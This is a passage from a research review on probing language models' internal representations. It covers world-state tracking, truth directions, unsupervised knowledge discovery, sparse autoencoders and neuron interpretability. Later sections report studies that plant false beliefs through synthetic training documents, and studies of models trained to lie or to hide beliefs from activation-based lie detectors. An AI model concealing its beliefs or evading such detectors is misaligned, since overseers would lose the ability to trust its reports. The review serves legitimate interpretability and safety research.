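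Feng and colleagues obtained similar results on Tulu-2-13b and Llama-2-13b-chat, which both derive from a 2023 model. They did not test texts in which facts change, which they left to future work. A probe that only detects which words belong together might output that the jar is in Box 2 when the text says "Remove the jar from Box 2".

### Boxes whose contents change

Tang and colleagues studied such changes with the boxes test, whose texts end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They first asked whether the model updates a record of all the boxes as it processes the text. If it does, probes should be able to read every object's location from the model's activations at the last token. They trained one probe for each of the 100 objects in the dataset to choose among the seven boxes and "not present". A second set of probes had the easier task of predicting whether the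 object is in the box named in the incomplete sentence.

In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all the boxes were right for fewer than 30 per cent of the objects mentioned in the text, where guessing would give about 12 per cent. The probes for the box in question were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, the first result is at most about 0.2 and the second about 0.8. Other probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the last token carried information about the other objects, but not about where they were.

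The model also didn't seem to work through the operations one at a time across its layers. If it had, the contents of Box 1 before the last operation should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but both were easiest to read in about the same layers. The model apparently collects the relevant information from the whole text in parallel, and only once the text names a box.

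Tang and colleagues traced how a language model retrieves an object that someone has put into a box, and found four groups of attention heads involved. The first group records the object's position at the earlier mention of Box 1. When the text mentions Box 1 again at the end, a second group retrieves that position from the earlier mention. A third group passes it to the last token, and a fourth uses it to fetch the object. The heads that handle "Put the watch into Box 1" partly differ from those that handle the opening description, but both sets use the same directions in the activations to pass on positions.

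This account is compatible with the success of propositional probes. They examine every token and assemble the facts afterwards, so they can work even if the model doesn't keep a complete summary in one place. A monitor that reads only the last token would miss most of the situation, even if the model could answer a question about any part of it.

### The removal tag

When an object is removed, the model must leave it out even though the text has mentioned it. CodeLlama-13B does this by marking the object as removed at the object's name. This mark, or removal tag, depends little on which box the sentence mentions. Tang and colleagues compared the score the model gives each object as its next word with and without a removal sentence. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell,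 though by less, when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question.

Besides the error with the hat removed from a box that never held it, the tag should cause two others. One should occur when two boxes each contain a pill and someone removes one pill, because the tag suppresses both. The other should occur when someone takes a peach out of one box and then puts it into another. The researchers wrote 300 texts of each kind, counted how often the model wrongly left the object out, and then erased the tag in the texts where it had done so.

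| Case | CodeLlama-13B: errors | Fixed by erasing the tag | Llama-3.1-70B: errors | Fixed by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object removed from a box that never held it | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object removed and then put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

All three predictions held for the smaller model. Erasing the tag restored the object in most errors of the first two kinds, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. It helped less when an object had been put back, probably because the model must also determine which operation came last. The larger model made almost no errors of this kind, so its 50 per cent is based on only a few texts. The fix is also less practical than it looks from the figures, because the researchers reported the best single layer for each case and erased the tag only where they already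 knew the answer was wrong.

The larger model made fewer errors in every case, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both date from 2024 or earlier. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model has little need to track all the boxes because every operation names its object, and they suggest that training could lead it to compute complete states.

### Worlds that exist only in the prompt

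In all these texts, the words keep their usual meanings. A model that works with unfamiliar software may instead have to learn from its prompt what the parts are and how they connect. In 2025, Park and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem. They arranged unrelated words on a grid and gave models a long random walk across it, so each word in the text was next to the previous word on the grid. The text never mentioned a grid, but after enough steps, the models' activations for the words came to reflect its layout.

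One measure of this is the normalised Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ over neighbours ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ over all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. Suppose three words stand in a row. If their activations are all equally far apart, two of the three pairs are neighbours and E is 2/3. If the activations lie on a line in the right order, one unit apart, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 4, and E falls to 2/6. A lower value means that neighbours on the grid have become more similar to each other than to the other words.

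In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2-13B can use such a layout. When the models continued the walk directly, they reliably chose a neighbouring word. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a separate reply, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the two. The layout was at least as clear in the activations in the second case, so a weaker representation of it can't explain the failure.

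In a harder task, the walk was followed by examples of a rule. Suppose one column of the grid reads "city, rope, wing, milk" and the rule is to move two steps down. Given examples such as "city" leading to "wing", the model would have to work out that "rope" leads to "milk". The walk never goes directly from "rope" to "milk", so the model can't copy the answer. On a grid of 16 words, the best accuracy was about 40 per cent. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75 per cent. They could therefore often learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a layout they had inferred themselves. The layout was also less clear in the activations for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk.

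Lepori and colleagues conclude that these representations are largely inert, meaning a probe can read them but the model can't use them for a new task. However, words that are neighbours on the grid also appear next to each other in the text, so their activations might become similar only because attention mixes in nearby words. The layout would then be a by-product of the walk rather than a map the model fails to use.

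They also tested four models that write out their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some did fairly well when the words formed a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were almost always right when the prompt described the layout. The researchers could judge these models only by their answers. Newer models have since overtaken them.

### Worked examples

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, improved the results by giving the model up to 32 complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own random walk, demonstration of the two-step rule and correct answer. The words were fruits, and every example placed them differently on the grid, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one example to the next. Lepori and colleagues had tried three examples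 that all placed the words identically on the grid, and their models still did poorly.

With the new examples, accuracy rose in all nine models tested. The researchers looked for the cause in three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a probe to map each fruit's activation to a point, so that neighbours on the grid would be close together. The probe recovered the layout equally well with and without worked examples, so the examples had not produced a better map. But a probe trained on prompts with worked examples could not properly recover the layout from prompts without them, because the model represented it along partly different directions in the two cases.

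To find out whether the models used the map, the researchers erased it from the activations. They removed the directions the probe had found, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they removed equally large components along random directions. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained worked examples. The researchers report similar results for open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families.

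Much of the improvement, however, came from simple elimination. On the 16-word grid, the demonstrations of the rule and the question together use 13 of the words, and the correct answer is always one of the other three. A model can learn from the demonstrations to choose a word that hasn't yet appeared in them or in the question. To measure this effect, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroyed the information about the layout but kept the words. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before. Elimination doesn't explain everything, because when the models chose one of the three remaining words, they were right more often than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. But the map seems to contribute only a modest part of the gain, even in the models where the erasure test shows that it matters.

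Newer commercial models gave clearer evidence of using the layout. With 32 worked examples and almost no room to write out reasoning, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent accuracy. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered the scores of GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, so these models must have used the order of the words. The researchers could see only the models' answers, so they couldn't check whether these models store the layout in the same form as the smaller ones.

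## Probing for facts about the real world and for truth

In the grid experiments, the prompt supplied every fact the model needed. A language model also learns facts about the real world in training, such as where Los Angeles is or when Cleopatra died, and researchers can check what they read from the model against an atlas or an encyclopedia. They can also look for a pattern that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, whatever the subject.

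### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether they could predict the locations of places from the activations of Llama-2, Meta's open models of that year. They ran about 40,000 place names through each model, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the predictions for new names closely matched the true coordinates (R² of 0.91). R² was 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Similar probes predicted dates, with an R² of 0.75 for news headlines, 0.84 for the deaths of historical figures and 0.89 for the release of songs, films and books.

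A high score doesn't prove that the model has a map. Suppose an activation recorded only that Lyon is in France. The probe could learn from its labels where France is, put every French town at the centre of the country, and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out all the places in one country when they fitted a probe, then tested the probe on that country. They scored each place by the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. A lower share is better, and guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the average share from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, because a model that represented places as a set of nested regions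 could produce the same result. When they left out a borough of New York, the share reached 0.43, which is close to guessing.

They also looked for evidence that the model uses this information. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a neuron whose activity tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set that activity to different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. This is direct evidence that the model uses the information, but it comes from one neuron and three titles.

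Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested more systematically whether a model uses the information that probes find, though they studied the positions of objects in a text rather than geography. Their texts contained sentences such as "The cup is above the table," and linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. They then added the direction for a chosen relation to the activation at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The model named the chosen relation in 74.3 per cent of cases. It did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 62 times in 100 for "in front of" and 5 times in 100 for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that can't explain the failure of "behind".

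The edit came just before the answer, so it may only have pushed the model towards the word "left", without changing a representation of the scene. A stronger test would move the cup and then ask about a third object whose position depends on it. The study also reports that relations such as "left" and "right" point in opposite directions. But the similarities it lists for these pairs are all positive, whereas exactly opposite directions would have a similarity of −1, so it is unclear how the comparison was meant.

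### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether Llama-2 models have a single direction that separates true statements from false ones. They used simple, undisputed ones such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To find out where to look for it, they gave the model a statement that put Chicago in Canada and asked it to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then replaced activations one at a time with those from the same statement about Toronto. Some of the activations that affected the answer were at the end of the statement, mainly at its closing punctuation, where the model could have combined the city and the country to determine whether the statement was true.

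Their probe uses the difference in means,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how this differs from an ordinary linear probe. Suppose the activations depend on truth and also on whether a statement is about Europe.

| Statement | Activation | Score with the difference in means | Score with weights (1, −1) |
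|---|---|---|---|
| True, about Europe | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, about elsewhere | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, about Europe | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, about elsewhere | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so θ is (2, 0). Used as a classifier, θ gets two of the four statements wrong, while an ordinary probe would find the weights (1, −1), which classify all four correctly. But θ is better for editing. Adding it to the activation of the false statement about Europe gives (3, 2), the activation of the true one. Adding (1, −1) instead is enough to raise the ordinary probe's score from −1 to 1, but it gives (2, 1), which matches no real statement. The ordinary probe's weights differ from the direction in which truth varies because they also cancel out the interference from Europe.

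On real activations, the two kinds of probe were about equally good at classifying statements in the larger models, but the difference in means was much better for editing. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to statements about cities, with and without "not", and used them to edit the model's activations on statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored each edit from 0, for no effect, to 1, for making the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In Llama-2-13B, the difference in means scored 0.85 for edits from false to true and 0.97 for the reverse, while an ordinary probe scored 0.33 and 0.52.

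The probes might be detecting probability instead of truth, because true sentences are often more likely. To test this, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to text with likely and unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some statements containing "not", where the likelier ending is often false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France. The truth probes' classification therefore depends on more than probability. The editing results distinguish truth from probability less clearly, because a direction fitted to the likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54. All the statements were also uncontroversial, so Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the truth direction could represent "commonly believed" instead of "true".

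### Searching for truth without labels

If people's labels limit what a probe can learn, one answer is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. The researchers turn each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into one text that answers yes and one that answers no, and save the model's activation for each.
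2. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect which word ends the text.
3. A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ that "yes" is right and p⁻ that "no" is right.
4. They choose the probe's weights to minimise the average, over all questions, of

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

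The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that got every answer backwards could have as low a loss as one that got every answer right, so someone still has to decide whether a high output means "true" or "false". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

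Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The method was still right 83.8 per cent of the time on that model, which suggests that it found something the model's answers did not show.

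The weakness is that many things besides truth flip between "yes" and "no". Suppose each prompt also gives the opinion of someone called Alice. "Alice would agree" is then correct for exactly one text in every pair, so a probe for Alice's opinion could have as low a loss as a probe for truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found that inserting text about an Alice distracted such detectors, and it predicts similar problems for other methods based on the consistency of knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

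### Negation and the standards for belief

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised an objection in 2023 that also applies to probes trained with labels. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to detect true statements, and these probes failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on statements containing "not". This is probably because a probe trained on statements without "not" can learn whether two names belong together instead of whether the statement is true.

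| Statement | True? | Do the names belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

Both properties fit the first two rows equally well, and they give opposite answers on the last two.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what a representation would have to do to count as something like a belief. Bets can reveal what a person believes, but a model has no use for money, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose judging its internal representations by four standards. Accuracy means that the representation is usually right about matters where the model should have knowledge. Coherence means that its values fit together logically, for example that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A probe that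 fails on statements containing "not" may be accurate on other statements, but it isn't coherent. Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects, and use means that the model relies on it to produce its output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Later work shows that the failure depends on which layer researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. When tested on statements with "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, where guessing scores 0.5, because they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. An early truth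 probe therefore mostly detects something like the association between names, and the model appears to compute the effect of "not" several layers later.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, link the failure to how capable a model is. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the 70B version trained to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failure came from the models, not the probes. As a control, they probed a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The scores were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so pretraining had produced the direction the probes found.

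The trend is plausible but less certain than the counts make it look. Bao and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, so a nearly useless probe could pass. They also probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that truth and the pattern that reverses with "not" were about equally strong. Some of the failures may therefore come from probing a model at too early a layer. More capable models may also resolve "not" in a smaller share of their layers.

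Uniformity is harder to achieve than coherence under negation. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82 on these statements, but one trained on two-city lists scored 0.57. In arithmetic, probes trained on two-step calculations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. The low scores may be partly because a model of this size has not worked out whether the statement is true by the time it ends, so the probe has no answer to detect. The researchers did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so they can't say how often this happened.

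The truth direction also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction became almost unrelated to the one for the bare statements. But adding the question helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to facts about cities. The four models they tested had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

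### Neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels must call every statement true or false, even one the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third label, "neither", and tested it on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their "neither" examples used invented names that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Existing probes often labelled such statements true or false with high confidence.

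Their own method trains one classifier for each of three labels and combines the scores into probabilities. It uses every token, because the words before the full stop already determine whether "Boston is in the US" is true. It then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of labels containing the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the probe is uncertain. The chosen probability is guaranteed only for statements like those used to calibrate the method.

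The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth is not the same as evidence of falsehood. The method also distinguished the three labels better than the other methods did when tested on a new subject. The evidence for "neither" is less secure, because an invented name is an odd string of letters and a classifier might respond to that oddness. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad want tests on more natural examples, such as events after a model's training.

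They also steered the model to test whether it uses the direction. They stopped it just before the last word, for example after "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation towards or away from "true". They then compared how much the probability changed for the correct ending and for a random ending of the same length. In units of the remaining variation in the data, the effect was 0.439 for their own direction and 0.155 for the difference in means. The difference in means did well in Marks and Tegmark's test, but there the model only had to judge a complete statement. A direction that helps a model judge a finished statement need not help it choose the right word. Success at steering is also weak evidence that a method recognises truth well, because an earlier two-direction method scored 0.411, almost as high as the new one, but was worse at recognising truth in new subjects.

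### False facts trained into a model

All these tests used facts that models had learned correctly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what a truth probe shows when a model has learned something false. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbooks, that presented a false claim as true, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary web text. In most cases the model then acted on the false claim. The model trained on the cake claim used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for an oven. Models usually kept to the false claims even when told that they had just been trained on something false.

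Slocum and colleagues fitted an ordinary truth probe to general knowledge and applied it to 24 such facts. For most of them, the probe labelled the false statement true and the correct one false. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Putting a false claim in the prompt, without any training, had much the same effect on the probe, yet models that had only been prompted often stopped asserting the claim when challenged. The probe therefore couldn't show whether a model would maintain a claim under challenge.

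In a stricter test, the researchers searched for any direction that could separate the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts it already knew to the test set, and trained probes on all but one of the 60 subjects at a time. They included the true implants so that a probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting which facts came from artificial documents. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events set after the model's training data ends, and three of the five set before it, which were the most plausible ones.

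A model may believe a falsehood even when the stricter probe catches it, because one such probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the artificial documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary text does. A model's behaviour can also be inconsistent. The model taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

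### Beliefs, roles and lies

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that existing measures can't distinguish a model that believes a false fact from one playing someone who does. Truth probes have trouble with role-play in general. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. When the answers come from different characters, a probe can do well by detecting the character rather than the falsehood.

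In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on models that say the opposite of what they believe. Across 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters, detectors based on activations worked better in more capable models when a prompt gave the models a reason to lie. These detectors did much worse on 13 models trained to hide a belief that their written reasoning revealed. A detector that read the reasoning was 82 per cent accurate on these models, giving lies and honest answers equal weight, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

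### Questions that people cannot answer

As in the story of the vault, the training examples for a probe fit both "true" and "what people would accept as true", which differ only where people are wrong. A coherence check can rule out bad probes, but a well-informed person's mistaken opinions can be coherent too. A convincing test would therefore train a probe on facts that anyone can check, then try it on statements that most people misjudge but that experiment, expert work or a computer-checked proof has settled. The people who build the probe would have to avoid using those answers to train it or to make any other choice, including which layer to read.

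Current probes fail even on some questions that people can easily answer. A person can count the German cities in a list of five within seconds, but a probe trained on lists of two does barely better than guessing. Probes on the models trained to answer falsely for Bob gave more hopeful results, but their success also varied widely by subject. To use a probe on questions nobody can answer, people would need some sign of whether it works on that subject. A "neither" label and calibrated probabilities would help, as would a check that the question's activations resemble those the researchers tested. Even with these, a probe's confidence wouldn't show that its answer to an unfamiliar question can be trusted.

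The probe should also read something the model uses. Researchers could test this by changing the supposed verdict on an unsolved question and seeing whether the model's later reasoning and plans change too. They don't need to know the answer to run this test. Propositional probes offer a related check, since the verdict should agree with the separate facts the model has recorded about the same situation.

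A probe that passed all these tests would still report only what the model believes, which may be false. For the model trained on the cake documents, an accurate probe would report 450°F. Trusting that the answer is true also requires evidence that the model is reliable on that subject, such as a record of its earlier answers to questions that people have since settled.

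## Splitting activations into named parts

A probe finds only what a researcher has chosen to look for. A probe for oven temperature, for example, doesn't show what else the model has recorded at the same token, even if that information matters more. Other methods try to list what an activation contains without deciding in advance what to look for. These lists are hard to read, partly because they are long and partly because the individual numbers in an activation don't each correspond to something people have a word for.

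### More features than dimensions

Researchers use the word "feature" for a single property that a model represents, such as a text being about chess. If every feature had its own number, a model could represent only as many features as an activation has numbers. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines the superposition hypothesis as the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This works if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time.

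Suppose a model had to represent three topics using activations of only two numbers. It could space the topics' directions evenly around a circle, with apples at (1, 0), rain at (−0.5, 0.87) and chess at (−0.5, −0.87). The activation for a text about several topics would be the sum of their directions. Each topic's score would be a weighted sum of the activation's two numbers, with the topic's direction supplying the weights.

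| Topics in the text | Activation | Apples | Rain | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apples | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| rain | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| apples and rain | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one topic is present, the scores identify it clearly. When two are present, the scores are weaker but still correct, and when all three are present, the topics cancel out. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so it can hold a huge number of directions that interfere with each other far less than these do.

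The drawback is that no single number has a clear meaning. In the example, the first number rises for apples and falls for rain and chess. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates the same difficulty with three neurons. The first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things "polysemantic".

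Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a model had two neurons and only two features, at (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron would respond to both features, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has numbers, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. For an activation h, it first computes how strongly each feature is active,

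fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

and then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions dᵢ and a constant c:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the use of many features, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. In the example with three topics, the activation (1, 0) equals the apple direction alone, and also equals twice the apple direction plus the rain and chess directions. Both give zero error, but the penalty is λ for the apple direction alone and 4λ for the combination, so training favours the single direction.

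The result is a list of numbered features without names. To label one, a person or another language model examines the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a short description. The description is a guess, and it can fit those texts but miss what the feature does in others.

A dictionary can also leave out much of what the model uses. To measure this, researchers replace an activation with the version rebuilt from the dictionary and let the model continue. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that this replacement at one layer, with the best dictionaries of the time, usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that the usual way of reporting the damage hid its size, because the same rise in prediction error is much more serious for a good model than for a poor one.

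That estimate doesn't show which facts are missing, since nobody has a full list of the features in a language model. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing dictionaries on models trained on chess and Othello, where the rules make it possible to list facts such as "there is a knight on F3". They checked whether any single feature matched each fact, and how much of the board the features could reconstruct together. The dictionaries recovered a good part of the board, but less than linear probes trained with labels did. The probes' success shows that the activations contained information about the board that the dictionaries missed.

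### A dispute about single neurons

These methods assume that a model's own neurons are too muddled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this assumption was wrong. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines the examples that had persuaded researchers, including Cammarata, to believe in superposition. The best-known was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both.

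These neurons are the units inside a transformer's MLPs. Each computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Because the activation can be positive or negative, Cammarata considers each sign, or pole, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. For comparison, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

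On this account, much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that gradually extend their original job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. These could be counted as one job or several. Cammarata says that the 90 per cent figure changes with this choice and with how many weak activations are included, and advises against treating it as precise.

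A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. From a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

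Researchers outside Goodfire had already found some support for using neurons as the units of analysis. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work from an Anthropic fellowship, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

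The 1 per cent and 90 per cent figures measure different things. Shone and Dunlap counted unrelated contributions in individual cases, while Cammarata counted a neuron's jobs across many texts. Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent related concepts, but that changing what a model says about the fact usually requires changing many of them, so reading a fact still means combining many neurons.

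*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Nobody could read a list of 286,000 neurons for each token, even if every neuron had a perfect label. The paper also re-examined the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, this time including a group of neurons that processes every token, which they had left untouched. With this group included, the share of neurons kept under the original rule rose from about 8 to 18 per cent.

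Other critics questioned how much readable neurons would explain. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people took up this research largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

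The dispute has made neurons a more credible starting point than they were in 2023, and using them requires no extra training. But a complete and readable account of a large model is still far off. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-standing aim of decomposing models completely to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

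### The Jacobian lens

A shorter list of parts has to leave out most of the activation. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced one method of this kind, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either next or later in the text. Each direction is therefore already labeled with its token, so nobody has to guess its meaning from examples.

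It improves on an older method, the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into word scores as if it came from the last layer. In early layers this often gives nonsense, because later layers rearrange information as well as adding to it. To estimate the rearrangement, the researchers measure how a tiny change to each number in the activation would change each number in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian, which they average over a thousand texts:

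J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the token whose activation changes, and t′ is the same position or a later one. In a single text, a direction may affect a word only because of what is asked in that text. Averaging keeps the directions that generally make the model more likely to output the word.

The lens then reads an activation h with

readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

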